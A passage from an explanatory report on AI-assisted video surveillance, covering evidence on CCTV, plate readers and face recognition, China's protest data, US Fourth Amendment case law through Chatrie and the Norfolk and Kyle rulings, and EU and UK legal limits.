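| Town and city centres | 33 | no significant change |
| Housing complexes | 10 | significant fall in 2 of the 10 |
| Public transport | 4 | no significant change in any study |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% fall |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% fall |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% fall |
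| Violent crime | 29 | no significant change |
| Disorder | 6 | no significant change |

People who steal from cars usually choose their target, so they can weigh the risk of a camera, but someone who throws a punch outside a pub probably doesn't think about it. This difference would explain much of the table, though none of the studies tested why cameras work. Of the 33 studies of town centres, seven found a fall in crime and three found a rise. Cameras can raise recorded crime by revealing offences that nobody would have reported, so police figures may understate the benefit. Only 6 of the 50 studies that could check whether offenders moved to nearby areas found any sign that they had.

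Schemes in which staff watched live video and responded to incidents reduced crime by 15%, while schemes without active monitoring produced no significant reduction. Crime fell by 34% where cameras were combined with several other measures, such as lighting and fencing, a much larger drop than where they were used alone or with one other measure.

The monitoring result suggests that AI analysis could reduce crime by watching cameras that nobody watches now. But staff were not assigned to camera schemes at random, and the schemes that could afford operators may also have had better cameras and more patrols. Operators can also send someone to an incident, whereas software only raises an alert, and in the French Olympic trial hardly any alerts led to a response. Piza and colleagues suggested that a city might get more for its money from extra operators or patrol officers than from add-on technology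 such as gunshot detectors.

### Plate readers and car theft

The review measured prevention but not how many cases cameras help to solve. The best evidence on both comes from the study of 216 American police agencies that adopted Flock's plate readers at different times. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, conducted the study and described their results in City Journal. Flock Safety says it gave them its installation dates but no money. They compared each agency's car thefts before and after its first camera with thefts at about 1,800 other agencies.

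Car thefts fell by about 11% in the year after the cameras went live. The typical recovered car came back about six hours sooner, but the cameras did not detectably increase the share of stolen cars that owners got back.

This deterrent effect is much larger than the gain in solved cases, which was only about one more theft solved in every 100. That is a little odd, because thieves have little reason to fear a camera that rarely leads to an arrest. They may overestimate the risk, or they may avoid roads with cameras and steal elsewhere. If some thieves moved to towns in the comparison group, the study would overstate the benefit, because each theft that moved would count as a fall in one town and a rise in another.

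Police also often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. Arrests had begun rising a few months before the cameras went live, which suggests that such a push was under way in some places. Other property crime did not fall as much as car theft, which Mourtgos and Adams take as a sign that the cameras caused the drop, but a campaign against car theft would produce the same pattern. The effect was also largest where car theft had been worst, and thefts tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without cameras. The 11% figure is still the best estimate available, though the cameras' actual effect could be smaller.

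Earlier studies found less effect on crime. *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (Lum and colleagues, 2011), a randomised trial in 30 high-crime places, found that patrol cars with plate readers had no detectable effect on car theft. In a similar trial in Arizona, police made more arrests and recovered more cars, but theft did not fall. Both trials tested readers on moving police cars, so they are weak evidence about networks of fixed cameras that run day and night.

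Some later studies looked promising at first and then weakened under closer analysis, as the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* describes:

- In Charlotte, North Carolina, Koper and Lum (2019) studied a network of nearly 100 fixed readers. Police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance after the researchers allowed for differences between the cases.
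- In Buffalo, New York, violent crime fell around roadblocks equipped with readers in a simple before-and-after comparison. It rose in an analysis that adjusted for the seasons.
- In Atlantic City, New Jersey, shootings, car thefts and property crime all fell after the police expanded their cameras, but the city had started another crime programme in the same month.

More evidence on license plate readers should exist. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a project that 93 agencies in 27 states had agreed to join. The institute lists the project as completed in June 2024 but lists no publications from it.

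Camera evidence can also make a weak case look strong. In September 2025 a Flock camera in Bow Mar, Colorado, correctly recorded Chrisanna Elser's truck passing through town around the time someone stole a parcel. An officer treated this as enough to issue a summons and declined to look at dashcam and doorbell footage that Elser offered. A more accurate plate reader would not have prevented the summons. The police dropped the case after Elser had spent two weeks gathering evidence of innocence.

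### Face recognition, arrests and violent crime

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in cities that had adopted the technology with changes in those that had not yet done so. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and felony violence, especially in cities that adopted early. The study found no increase in racial disparity in arrests for violent offences. However, Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 U.S. cities in 2016 and found that police use of facial recognition was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people, and therefore a wider racial gap.

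The results may be compatible, because the first study covered only arrests for violent crime. Following cities over time is a stronger design than comparing them in one year, since cities that buy face recognition may already police differently from those that don't. But police departments add new databases, tactics and staff along with new software, so it is hard to credit one tool with a fall in homicides. American police in those years used face recognition mostly to search photographs after a crime, so the studies provide little evidence about cameras that scan crowds.

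London's Metropolitan Police reported in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* that crime in the pilot area in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with the same six months a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls fell by 21%. The force gave no figures for a similar area without cameras, so the fall might have happened without them.

The cameras were also on for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months, based on 173 arrests at one every 35 minutes. Any effect on crime would have to come from the arrests, or from offenders who stayed away because they didn't know when the cameras were running. The arrests are better evidence of a benefit. Those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap, and 37 people who had breached conditions set by a court.

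Official counts can also leave out some police use of the technology. Gizmodo reported that New Orleans police data showed no arrests from face recognition matches between October 2022 and July 2023. That count probably left out the arrests officers made on alerts from Project NOLA's private cameras.

### Protest in China

*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), tries to measure whether surveillance reduces unrest. The four economists took 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched these events with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and face-recognition companies.

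Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest rose. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. Because troubled places buy the most, a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of unrest. The economists got around the problem with the weather:

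1. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder or rain affected whether a prefecture had unrest too. A statistical procedure started from 18 weather measurements and picked the combinations that best predicted it.
2. This gave each prefecture a measure of how favourable its weather was to unrest in each quarter, which the police could not influence.
3. The economists then checked whether equally favourable weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more face recognition.

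A one-standard-deviation increase in police face recognition cut the effect of favourable weather on protest by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of face recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by half or more. Cameras on their own had no such effect, which fits the finding that CCTV does little to reduce crime when nobody is monitoring the cameras.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Given the study's margins of error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. Although the weather is random, police purchases of face recognition are not, so the forces that bought it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, did not weaken the effect of the weather, so the result doesn't seem to be explained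 by some local governments being more modern or competent in general. Allowing for earlier police hiring barely changed the result.

News reports are an imperfect record of unrest where the press is censored. If officials tightened censorship while they bought cameras, protests would seem to fall even if they hadn't. The economists reply that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. The study also can't separate people who stayed home out of fear from people the police had already detained.

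Police departments that bought face recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some patrols, and a government that needs fewer people to control a city depends less on their loyalty. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end before vision-language models arrived, which could search for a banner or a gathering as well as a face.

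The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting, although exports were rare (176 deals among 7,837 companies). *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a companion paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China, especially in years of unrest at home. These purchases don't show that the technology worked as well abroad, where police may lack records of faces and identities like China's.

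### Speech and everyday behaviour

People may also change lawful behaviour when they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This is harder to measure than crime because nobody records people's decisions to stay away from a meeting.

The clearest measurements concern the internet. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views had been rising until June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on mass data collection by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Views then dropped suddenly and kept declining. The drop suggests that some people avoided the articles even though reading them was legal. Public interest in terrorism may also have faded, but that would not easily explain such an abrupt change.

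Ordinary cameras seem to have had little effect of this kind. An earlier review of 13 English CCTV schemes, which the College of Policing also summarises, found that cameras neither attracted people to an area nor kept them away. Similarly, Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, says life in London has gone on much as before even though cameras are everywhere. Ball, who reported on the Snowden documents for The Guardian, thinks this is because nobody watches most of the footage.

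That explanation makes the older evidence a poor guide to AI analysis. People who ignore a camera that nobody watches might behave differently near one that can name them and keep a searchable record. Or they might get used to it, as they got used to phones that track their location. A test would have to compare attendance at protests or meetings before and after a city announced that its cameras recognised faces. Weather or other news could easily hide a modest effect.

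### Whether perfect enforcement would stop laws from changing

Schneier and Penney argue in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) that the greatest harm would be slow and hard to see. They expect systems that notice every minor offence, add it to the offender's official record and issue the fine immediately. They compare these systems to speed cameras that could enforce any rule.

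Schneier and Penney's main examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Both were once illegal and widely thought immoral, and many people came to accept them before the law changed. That acceptance depended on people who broke the law and got away with it for long enough to show others that no harm came of it. Schneier and Penney argue that if software had caught all of these people, the public would never have seen their examples and the law would have stayed as it was.

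The argument is plausible, but people mostly broke those laws in private, where street cameras can't see. However, records of movement can reveal private conduct. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, where marijuana is illegal, used Flock's network to find Edward Abrams-Phillips, who was wanted on a warrant. According to the Reason Foundation, the network's records also showed repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and the deputies cited those trips, along with a claimed smell of marijuana, to justify searching the car.

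Strict enforcement could also speed up reform in some cases. If every marijuana smoker had been fined, millions of voters would have had a reason to demand a new law. Strictly enforcing laws against gay sex would have helped gay people much less, because they were a small minority and most voters would never have been punished. Complete enforcement is unlikely, since police already ignore most of the alerts they get. A government is more likely to record everyone's minor offences and punish only the people it dislikes, which would frighten dissidents without provoking the majority.

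Supporters of surveillance make the strong counterargument that most people want the police to enforce most laws. American police made an arrest in only 8.2% of car thefts in 2023, according to Mourtgos and Adams. Patchy enforcement can also let officers' prejudices influence whom they stop, whereas a speed camera fines every driver who exceeds the limit. The researcher Charles Fain Lehman argued in The Atlantic that plate readers probably help to solve and deter crime, and that the answer to abuse is "smart regulation, not bans". Johnson and Johnson, who worked on the 2022 study of racial disparity, similarly argue that the technology itself is not the real problem with police face recognition.

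This is a good answer to people who would ban every camera, but it doesn't fully answer Schneier and Penney, who are concerned with laws that most people later came to think wrong. Enforcing an unjust law evenly doesn't make it just. Enforcing any law evenly also requires surveilling people evenly, and police choose where to put cameras and whom to add to a watchlist.

The benefits with the best evidence don't require keeping a record of everyone. A plate reader can detect a stolen car by checking each plate against a list and immediately deleting those that don't match. Investigating a robbery afterwards requires stored records of everyone who drove past, but there is much weaker evidence that those records help police solve more crimes.

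## When US courts treat camera tracking as a search

American police can usually search stored plate-reader records without a warrant. Whether the Constitution allows this depends on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. If a court treats a government act as a search, police normally need a warrant, which a judge should grant only on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If the act isn't a search, the amendment doesn't restrict it, even if police have no reason to suspect the person. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), judges have mostly decided whether an act is a search by asking whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

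### Public roads and company records

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a beeper in a container of chloroform and followed its signal to a suspect's cabin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search. It reasoned that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in going from one place to another, because anyone there can see the car. As Bankston and Soltani point out, the Court also suggested that different principles might apply if police adopted "dragnet-type" practices that could watch any citizen around the clock. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, the Court held that monitoring a beeper inside a private home was a search.

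The other old rule is the third-party doctrine. People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily share with someone else, including a company. In the 1970s the Court applied this rule to bank records and dialed phone numbers, so police could get both without a warrant.

### How long-term tracking became a search

All nine justices agreed in *Jones* (2012) that police had searched a suspect by tracking his car with a GPS device for 28 days, but they gave different reasons. Five relied on officers having attached the device to his car, which doesn't apply to cameras because they never touch the car. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, and Justice Sotomayor, writing alone, argued that long-term GPS monitoring violates a reasonable expectation of privacy in most investigations, even on public roads. Alito set no exact limit, but wrote that the line "was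 surely crossed before the 4-week mark".

Lawyers call the idea behind these opinions the mosaic theory. A passer-by could see any one trip and learn little from it, but a record of every trip can show whether someone attends church each week, drinks heavily or is having an affair. The appeals court that heard *Jones* before the Supreme Court did, under the name *United States v. Maynard* (2010), used examples like these.

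Under the theory, police can't tell in advance when a collection of harmless observations becomes a search. An officer who knows that four weeks of tracking requires a warrant still doesn't know whether six days does. The law professor Orin Kerr complained that nobody had explained how the reasoning would apply to other kinds of surveillance.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Police had obtained phone records giving 12,898 locations for a robbery suspect's phone over 127 days, about 101 a day, according to the federal district court's summary in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (E.D. Va. 2026). The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine, because modern life practically requires a phone and a phone reports its location automatically. But it called the decision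 narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools "such as security cameras".

Baltimore's police used a contractor's planes to photograph about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, and the contractor kept the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, but analysts could follow a dot from place to place and use other information to work out who it was. The city ended the programme after mixed results. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three neighbouring states, narrowly ruled that police conduct a search when they access such images. The majority compared the programme to attaching an ankle monitor to everyone in the city, even though the planes recorded nothing at night or indoors. That makes the ruling the closest precedent for a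 dense network of street cameras.

### Chatrie and two hours of phone data

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He had approached while talking on a mobile phone, so police obtained a geofence warrant, which names a place and a time instead of a suspect. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* describes how it worked:

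1. Google gave police the locations, without names, of 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the half-hour before or after the robbery.
2. Police picked nine, and Google provided their movements over two hours, including outside the circle.
3. Police picked three, and Google provided the users' names. One was Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The government argued that two hours of data was far less than the months in *Carpenter*. Justice Kagan replied for the majority that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that "Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies". The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. Kagan answered that Google had not explained how much data the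 feature would collect when it asked users to turn it on, and that people carry smartphones to use what is on them.

The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Jackson would have struck it down because no judge supervised the later steps, in which police and Google chose whose data to examine. The Fourth Circuit scheduled argument in October 2026, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in 2024 that the Constitution forbids all geofence warrants, as EFF notes. Chatrie may gain nothing even if the warrant is found invalid, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. Google no longer keeps the data on its own servers, so police can't repeat this search.

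*Chatrie* fits awkwardly with the mosaic theory, under which a large amount of tracking is a search but a small amount is not. Kagan rejected the idea that protection begins only when police go too far. Under that reasoning, a judge must decide which kinds of record the Fourth Amendment protects, and the number of days or sightings matters much less.

### From phone records to cameras

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that the ruling could reach well beyond phones. Ferguson told Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that real-time crime centres with cameras on every corner "create the exact same problem". The argument has four steps:

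1. People can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in a record of their movements, including movements that strangers could see.
2. The protection covers a few hours as well as several months.
3. It doesn't disappear because a company made the record.
4. A camera network whose software recognises people or cars creates the same kind of record, covering everyone who passes.

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* support the first three steps, at least for phones. The fourth is open to dispute, because a phone goes into its owner's home, doctor's office and political meetings, while a street camera stays outside. The Court gave this as a reason in *Carpenter* for treating phone records as more revealing than data from a GPS device on a car. But tracking people indoors can't be a requirement, since Jones's GPS device followed only a car and the Baltimore planes recorded only what was outdoors. Plate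 readers also don't show who is driving, so face recognition, which identifies the person, fits the argument better.

Kagan's opinion compared location records to emails and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. Few people would regard a city's video of them as their own. The difference matters most to Justice Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote because he considered the data Chatrie's property. The other five justices in the majority didn't require a property right, but they might still hesitate to extend the ruling to records that the government made itself.

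In other ways, state ownership of the cameras helps Ferguson's argument. A pedestrian who walks past a police camera doesn't choose to share anything with a company, so the third-party doctrine hardly applies. It is harder to say when the search happens, since police who own the cameras never have to ask anyone for the footage. The Fourth Circuit said in the Baltimore case that it happens when police look at the data. Under that rule, a city could record everyone without a warrant and would need one only to look somebody up.

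The argument that camera tracking is a search is strongest for a searchable archive, such as a written log of everything a city's cameras have recorded. It is weak for live systems that check each face or plate against a list and delete those that don't match, because they keep no record of anyone's movements. It is weakest for a shopkeeper who gives a detective one recording after a robbery, because the Fourth Amendment restricts governments and leaves the owner free to help.

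### The Norfolk case

Norfolk's police run 176 Flock cameras, and two local drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city over them in 2024. The cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times in four and a half months of early 2025. The drivers objected to the network as a whole rather than to any single photograph. They argued that it let police reconstruct their lives, because officers could fill in the gaps between cameras with other information, as analysts had done with Baltimore's dots. Their experts showed that plate data and traffic models could help reconstruct a route.

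The city replied that taking photographs isn't tracking, and that its police had never looked up either driver's plate. It also argued that the cameras covered too little of the city. Norfolk has 75 camera clusters and about 1,700 miles of road, or roughly one cluster for every 23 miles.

Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. He accepted that the drivers were entitled to challenge the city's use of the cameras, but found that the system could not reveal the whole of anyone's movements, even if police searched it. It captured each driver's full plate two or three times a day on average, compared with 101 phone locations a day in *Carpenter*, although both drivers were among the 5% it photographed most. On days with several sightings, these were typically 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart. Davis compared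 the system's view to Baltimore's aerial images covered by a sheet of black paper with 75 holes in it.

Davis also rejected the argument about filling in gaps. In Baltimore the images contained a person's whole path, and police only had to add the name. In Norfolk they would have to supply most of the path themselves, by tailing the driver or collecting doorbell footage. The more of this work they had to do, he reasoned, the less the cameras could be said to track anyone. He concluded that plate readers might become too intrusive at some point, but that Norfolk's were "not today". In a footnote, he suggested that the result might be different with cameras on one street corner after another.

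The finding that the cameras miss most journeys is hard to dispute, but the comparison of numbers looks weaker since *Chatrie*. Two or three sightings a day add up to 42 to 63 over the 21 days that Norfolk keeps its data. Google's feature recorded a location about every two minutes, or about 60 in two hours. The main difference is that Chatrie's locations formed an unbroken trail, while a driver's sightings in Norfolk are scattered over three weeks.

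Software could also undermine Davis's point about police work. He considered only the tools that Norfolk used, and assumed that officers would have to connect the sightings. If a program matches a car or pedestrian across cameras and records the estimated route between them, the technology supplies the path, as it did in Baltimore. A city's tracking could then become a search even if the city added no cameras.

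The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, and Soyfer and Frommer (2026) set out their case in April in *Opening Brief of Appellants*. A week later, groups including the ACLU, EFF and the Policing Project filed briefs supporting them. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* urges the court to treat the programme as a search because of the technology's "sprawling surveillance capabilities". The appeal was still pending in October, according to Smalley (2026) in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*. Unlike Davis, the appeals court will have *Chatrie* to guide it.

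### Judges disagree

Courts had almost always sided with the police on plate readers. In 2025 the Court of Appeals of Virginia applied *Knotts* to the same Norfolk cameras and found no search, reasoning that drivers show their movements to anyone who wants to look. On 1 October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, departed from this pattern in *United States v. Kyle*.

Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's database, typing "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. His only ground for suspicion was the car's California plate, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. Alaniz questioned Kyle about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Judge Hill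 excluded the drugs from evidence. Relying on *Chatrie*, she answered the argument about public roads by noting that phones also move through public places.

Frommer, who represents the Norfolk drivers, expects the decision to be "the first of many". Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* argues that plate readers make separate observations on public roads, whereas a phone travels with its owner. In late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, took the same view. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he called the records snapshots and refused to speculate about what Flock might be able to do later. Neither ruling binds other judges.

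| Case | What police used | Records of one person | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts*, Supreme Court, 1983 | Beeper | One journey | No |
| *Jones*, Supreme Court, 2012 | GPS device on a car | 28 days, continuous | Yes |
| *Carpenter*, Supreme Court, 2018 | Phone-company records | 127 days, 101 locations a day | Yes |
| Baltimore, appeals court, 2021 | Cameras on planes | Up to 45 days, in daylight | Yes |
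| Norfolk, trial court, January 2026 | 176 local plate readers | 21 days, 2 to 3 sightings a day | No |
| *Chatrie*, Supreme Court, June 2026 | Google location records | 2 hours, a location every 2 minutes | Yes |
| *Kyle*, trial court, October 2026 | Flock's national database | A month, more than 50 sightings | Yes |

The Norfolk case and *Kyle* involve similar numbers of sightings, but Alaniz could search cameras in several states. Hill also gave more weight to the fact that the system records everyone and returns results on demand.

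Two more appeals courts may settle the matter for their own regions. Bilyk (2026) reported in September, in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*, that one in Chicago had taken up Illinois's plate readers. The other, the Sixth Circuit, is considering *United States v. Sturdivant*. Crocker (2026) explains in *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* that police investigating robberies around Cleveland knew the make, model and colour of the robber's car but not its plate, so they searched two databases for cars of that description. The trial judge called the issue "close and difficult" before ruling for the police.

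*Sturdivant* is the closest of these cases to plain-language video search. As with a geofence, police start with a place, a time and a description, and look through everyone's records to find a suspect. If courts treat this as a search, police will have to show that a warrant can cover it, a question *Chatrie* left to the Fourth Circuit. If such warrants are valid, the protection may be modest. Ferguson says a warrant can work "less as a shield than a key", and Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020.

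### A tenfold fall in cost as the test

Bankston and Soltani tried to replace the vague line in the *Jones* opinions with a number. They argue that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it. This rule would restore the protection that high costs used to provide. Under their test, beeper tracking needs no warrant, as in *Knotts*, because it costs far more than a tenth as much as a five-car tail. GPS tracking does need one, because it is about 300 times cheaper than using a beeper.

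Machine analysis of video easily passes the threshold under some assumptions. At Patel's settings, it is 200 times cheaper than a minimum-wage guard watching one camera, but only four times cheaper than a guard watching 50. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most expensive model priced earlier, analysis costs about 70 cents an hour per camera. That is roughly a tenth of the cost of a guard watching one camera, and about the same as the cost per camera of a guard watching ten. Courts would also have to extend the test before applying it to video, because it leaves out the cost of reviewing information.

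The cost comparison is clearer for tracking individuals. At Flock's usual price of about $3,000 a year per camera, a network like Norfolk's costs about $528,000 a year. Tailing one person with five cars all year would cost about $2.4 million. If police used the network to track at least three people, it would cost less than a tenth as much as tailing them, even counting the full cost of the network. The cameras would leave gaps that a tail would not, though.

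In *Knotts*, the Supreme Court refused to treat police surveillance as unconstitutional just because it was efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that they object only to sudden, radical increases in police power, and they admit that their threshold of a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A more serious objection is that cheap surveillance isn't always intrusive. A plate reader that keeps only the plates matching a list of stolen cars is far cheaper than an officer with a notebook, but it reveals almost nothing about other drivers.

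Gradual price falls cause another problem. If analysis becomes three times cheaper each year, no year's version is ten times cheaper than the last. The paper compares each technology with the previous generation to avoid this, but software that improves every few months has no clear generations. A large fall in cost therefore works better as evidence that a practical protection has gone than as a rule that decides cases on its own. The Court used cost this way in *Carpenter*, when it called phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient".

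### Data the government buys

Police can sometimes buy location data instead of demanding it. Many phone apps collect this data, and data brokers combine records from different apps and sell them. Under current practice, police don't need a warrant for these purchases.

Kagan's opinion has wording that supports both sides on whether *Chatrie* changes this. She writes in the introduction that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand the information", but later that they conduct a search when they "acquire that information". Buying information fits only the second wording. The police in *Chatrie* compelled Google with a warrant, so the Court didn't have to choose between the two.

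The argument for applying the Fourth Amendment to purchases is that police get the same data they would get with a warrant. If clicking "agree" in an app doesn't end a user's expectation of privacy when police use a warrant, it would be odd if it did when they buy the data. The argument against is that brokers sell willingly, often to advertisers too, and the government compels nobody. Gorsuch's opinion gives some support to both sides. He considered the records Chatrie's property, which suggests that a company can't simply sell them, but he also stressed that the government had compelled Google to "rummage through" them.

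EFF and the Institute for Justice think the ruling could limit purchases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock off*. Language models make bulk purchases more useful, and Faiza Patel's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans.

For plate records, *Kyle* may be the more useful precedent. Flock sells police forces access to its system and wasn't forced to give Alaniz anything, but Hill still treated his query as a search. If higher courts agree, it will be hard to argue that police can avoid the Fourth Amendment by paying a broker for phone records, which reveal more than plate records do. Members of Congress have proposed closing the gap by statute instead.

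A court can rule on an agency's purchase of data only if somebody challenges it. A warrant creates records that a defence lawyer can ask to see, but an agency that uses bought data only to find a suspect, and then gathers its evidence in other ways, may never mention the purchase in court.

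## Statutes that limit video surveillance

Legislatures can set rules before anyone installs a camera, whereas courts rule on one case at a time. Statutes can also cover shops and landlords, while the Fourth Amendment restricts only governments. Most of the laws so far concern faces or number plates, which software could recognize long before it could search video for a description such as "man in a purple shirt".

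### Europe's ban on live identification

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence in general, bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. Article 5, reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, covers all "real-time" remote biometric identification, so it also applies to software that recognises people by their gait. Police may use such systems only for these purposes:

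- to look for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The listed crimes include murder, rape and armed robbery, but not burglary or car theft.

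Even then, the country must have passed its own law allowing the use, and officers can use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. The force has to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use and limit the time, area and people covered to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, officers can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data, including the results.

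London's deployments would probably break these rules. About a fifth of the arrests in the Croydon pilot were for breaching court conditions, and those arrests would rarely fit any of the three purposes. An EU police force would have to justify every name on its watchlist.

Article 5 also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV. It bans using biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation as well, but that ban doesn't cover police who categorise biometric data. A police search of footage for people of one race might therefore not break that ban, though discrimination law could still forbid the search.

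These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. National regulators enforce them and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its regulators can also fine public bodies. The Act does not cover military and national-security uses, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so an intelligence agency could run a system that the police are banned from using.

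### Recorded video

Police who search recordings for a suspect's face will need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest (European Commission's *Article 26*). They won't need approval for the first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime (myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10*). A detective could identify a robber from a picture without approval, but would need it to search other footage for the robber's face. Under the Act's explanatory text, such searches should be limited to particular people, places and times, and to a closed set of lawfully obtained footage (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95*).

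These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with the Act's other duties for "high-risk" systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Legislators split the AI changes from a larger package and passed them quickly to meet the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The omnibus did not change the ban on live identification. It added two bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and on those that make sexual images of children.

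In 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation, the digital-rights group CDT Europe called its distinction between live and recorded identification arbitrary. The group argued in a briefing that police could stockpile pictures of everyone's faces and search them later, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. The Act treats identification after a short delay as live, so police can't avoid the ban on live identification by waiting a minute. But software can now process a day's footage overnight, and that would be hard to call live.

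In March 2025, three months before the Budapest Pride march, Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies. Attending one is a minor offence, which could not justify live identification under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Critics said the law broke the Act, but police who photograph a march and run the pictures through their software afterwards can argue that the ban on live identification doesn't apply.

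### Britain uses the technology first and legislates later

Britain has no statute on face recognition. Police in England and Wales rely on common-law powers, on data-protection, human-rights and equality law, and on guidance. According to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), a resident of Croydon would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the force's own policies to understand the basis for scanning faces on the high street. Police immediately delete the image of anyone who doesn't match the watchlist.

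In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Home Office's *Options assessment* cites the case as a reason for new legislation. Forces tightened their policies, and the Metropolitan Police won its own case in 2026, so the present arrangement is legal.

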